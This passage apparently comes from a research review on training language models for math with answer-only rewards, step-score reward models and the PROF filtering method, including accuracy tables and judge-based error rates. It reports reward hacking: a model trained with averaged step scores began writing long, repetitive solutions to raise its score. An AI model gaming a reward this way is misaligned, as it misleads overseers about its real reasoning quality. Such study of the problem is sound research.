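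The judge's mistakes also add up over many samples, because CoT-Pass@K counts a problem as solved if the judge accepts just one. Suppose a model never solves a problem soundly, 1% of its samples reach the right answer by luck, and the judge accepts a tenth of those. With 1,024 samples, CoT-Pass@K would count the problem as solved 64% of the time. This kind of error would tend to help the base model, which produced many of the lucky answers, so it doesn't easily explain the trained model's lead. It would be a more serious problem if the judge rejected the base model's sound solutions because their style was unfamiliar or terse.

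Wen and colleagues repeated the training and used the same judge to track the share of correct answers with correct reasoning, which is one minus the process error rate. This share rose throughout training. But after 180 training steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of the responses still had flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, the share of correct answers grew faster than the share of those answers with correct reasoning.

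Ye and colleagues had Claude judge the reasoning, and it found flaws in 26.28% of correct responses from a 7-billion-parameter base model and in 8% of those from a version trained with GRPO. The first figure comes from 2,000 samples before training and the second from test problems, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure improvement. Still, the lower rate after training is consistent with the results from Wen and colleagues, even though Ye and colleagues argue that answer-only rewards don't reliably improve reasoning.

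Uesato and colleagues mainly compared training methods, and *Right Is Not Enough* examined models only after training, so neither study's human checks settle the question. Answer-only training probably makes sound reasoning more common in competition mathematics while continuing to reward the flawed solutions that remain. The evidence that sound reasoning becomes more common comes mostly from language model judges.

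### Using step scores to filter the training data

Adding step scores directly to the reward can make a model's solutions worse. When Ye and colleagues averaged a process reward model's scores and added them to the final-answer reward, the trained model began writing long, repetitive solutions that raised the average. They used Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on labels that a judge had confirmed, so better labels didn't prevent the problem.

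Their alternative, PROF, uses the scores only to decide which solutions to train on:

1. Sample eight solutions to a question and check their final answers.
2. Average the step scores of each solution, with a penalty if it has only one step or at least 30.
3. Keep four solutions, with right and wrong answers as evenly balanced as possible.
4. Among those with right answers, keep the ones with the highest average scores.
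5. Train on the four, with rewards based only on their final answers.

If five solutions have the right answer and average scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, PROF keeps the first two. A flawed solution that the reward model scores at 0.4 then gets no reinforcement, but a flawed solution scored at 0.9 does. The basic version of PROF picks wrong-answer solutions at random. Another version also uses the step scores for these solutions, to try to drop those that contain sound reasoning.

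The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen 1.5B (%) | Qwen 7B (%) | Llama 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 23.4 | 11.6 |
| Final answers only | 37.2 | 49.9 | 23.6 |
| Step scores added to the reward | 35.3 | 47.3 | 15.7 |
| PROF, right answers filtered by score | 40.2 | 50.6 | 25.4 |
| PROF, both groups filtered by score | 39.6 | 51.7 | 22.7 |

Filtering beat adding the scores to the reward in every case, and the basic version beat answer-only training on all three models. PROF samples twice as many solutions as the answer-only runs in the table, but it also did better on the 7-billion-parameter model when Ye and colleagues matched the amount of computation.

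The filter removes flawed solutions only moderately well. When Ye and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the base model's correct responses, they removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from random removal. The flawed share would therefore fall from about 26% to 18%.

Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct responses from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained with ordinary GRPO. Even with 500 responses from each model, the two-point gap would be only slightly larger than its standard error of 1.6 points. Ye and colleagues also report that rollouts from the PROF model's steps succeeded more often. This shows only that the right answer was easier to reach from those steps, though they treat it as evidence of better reasoning.

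### Certifying that reasoning is sound

Someone who wants to rely on the argument needs labels for validity, because the labels should prevent false positives. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but gives the correct answer, 1/4, so a label based on the chance of success or on progress would not flag the error, even with a perfect estimate.

Nikulkov compares models on ProcessBench, a related task. His best model trained only on outcomes has an average F1 of 44.9, against 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which learned from step labels. The second model is also about nine times as large and comes from a different family, so the labels don't account for the whole gap.

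Certification also requires combining step scores differently than training does. Ye and colleagues got better training results from the average score than from the lowest one (51.7% against 50.9%), partly because the average is less sensitive to a single badly scored step. But one invalid step can break a proof. A solution with nine steps scored at 0.95 and one at 0.1 has an average of about 0.87, which looks safe, while multiplying the scores gives about 0.06.
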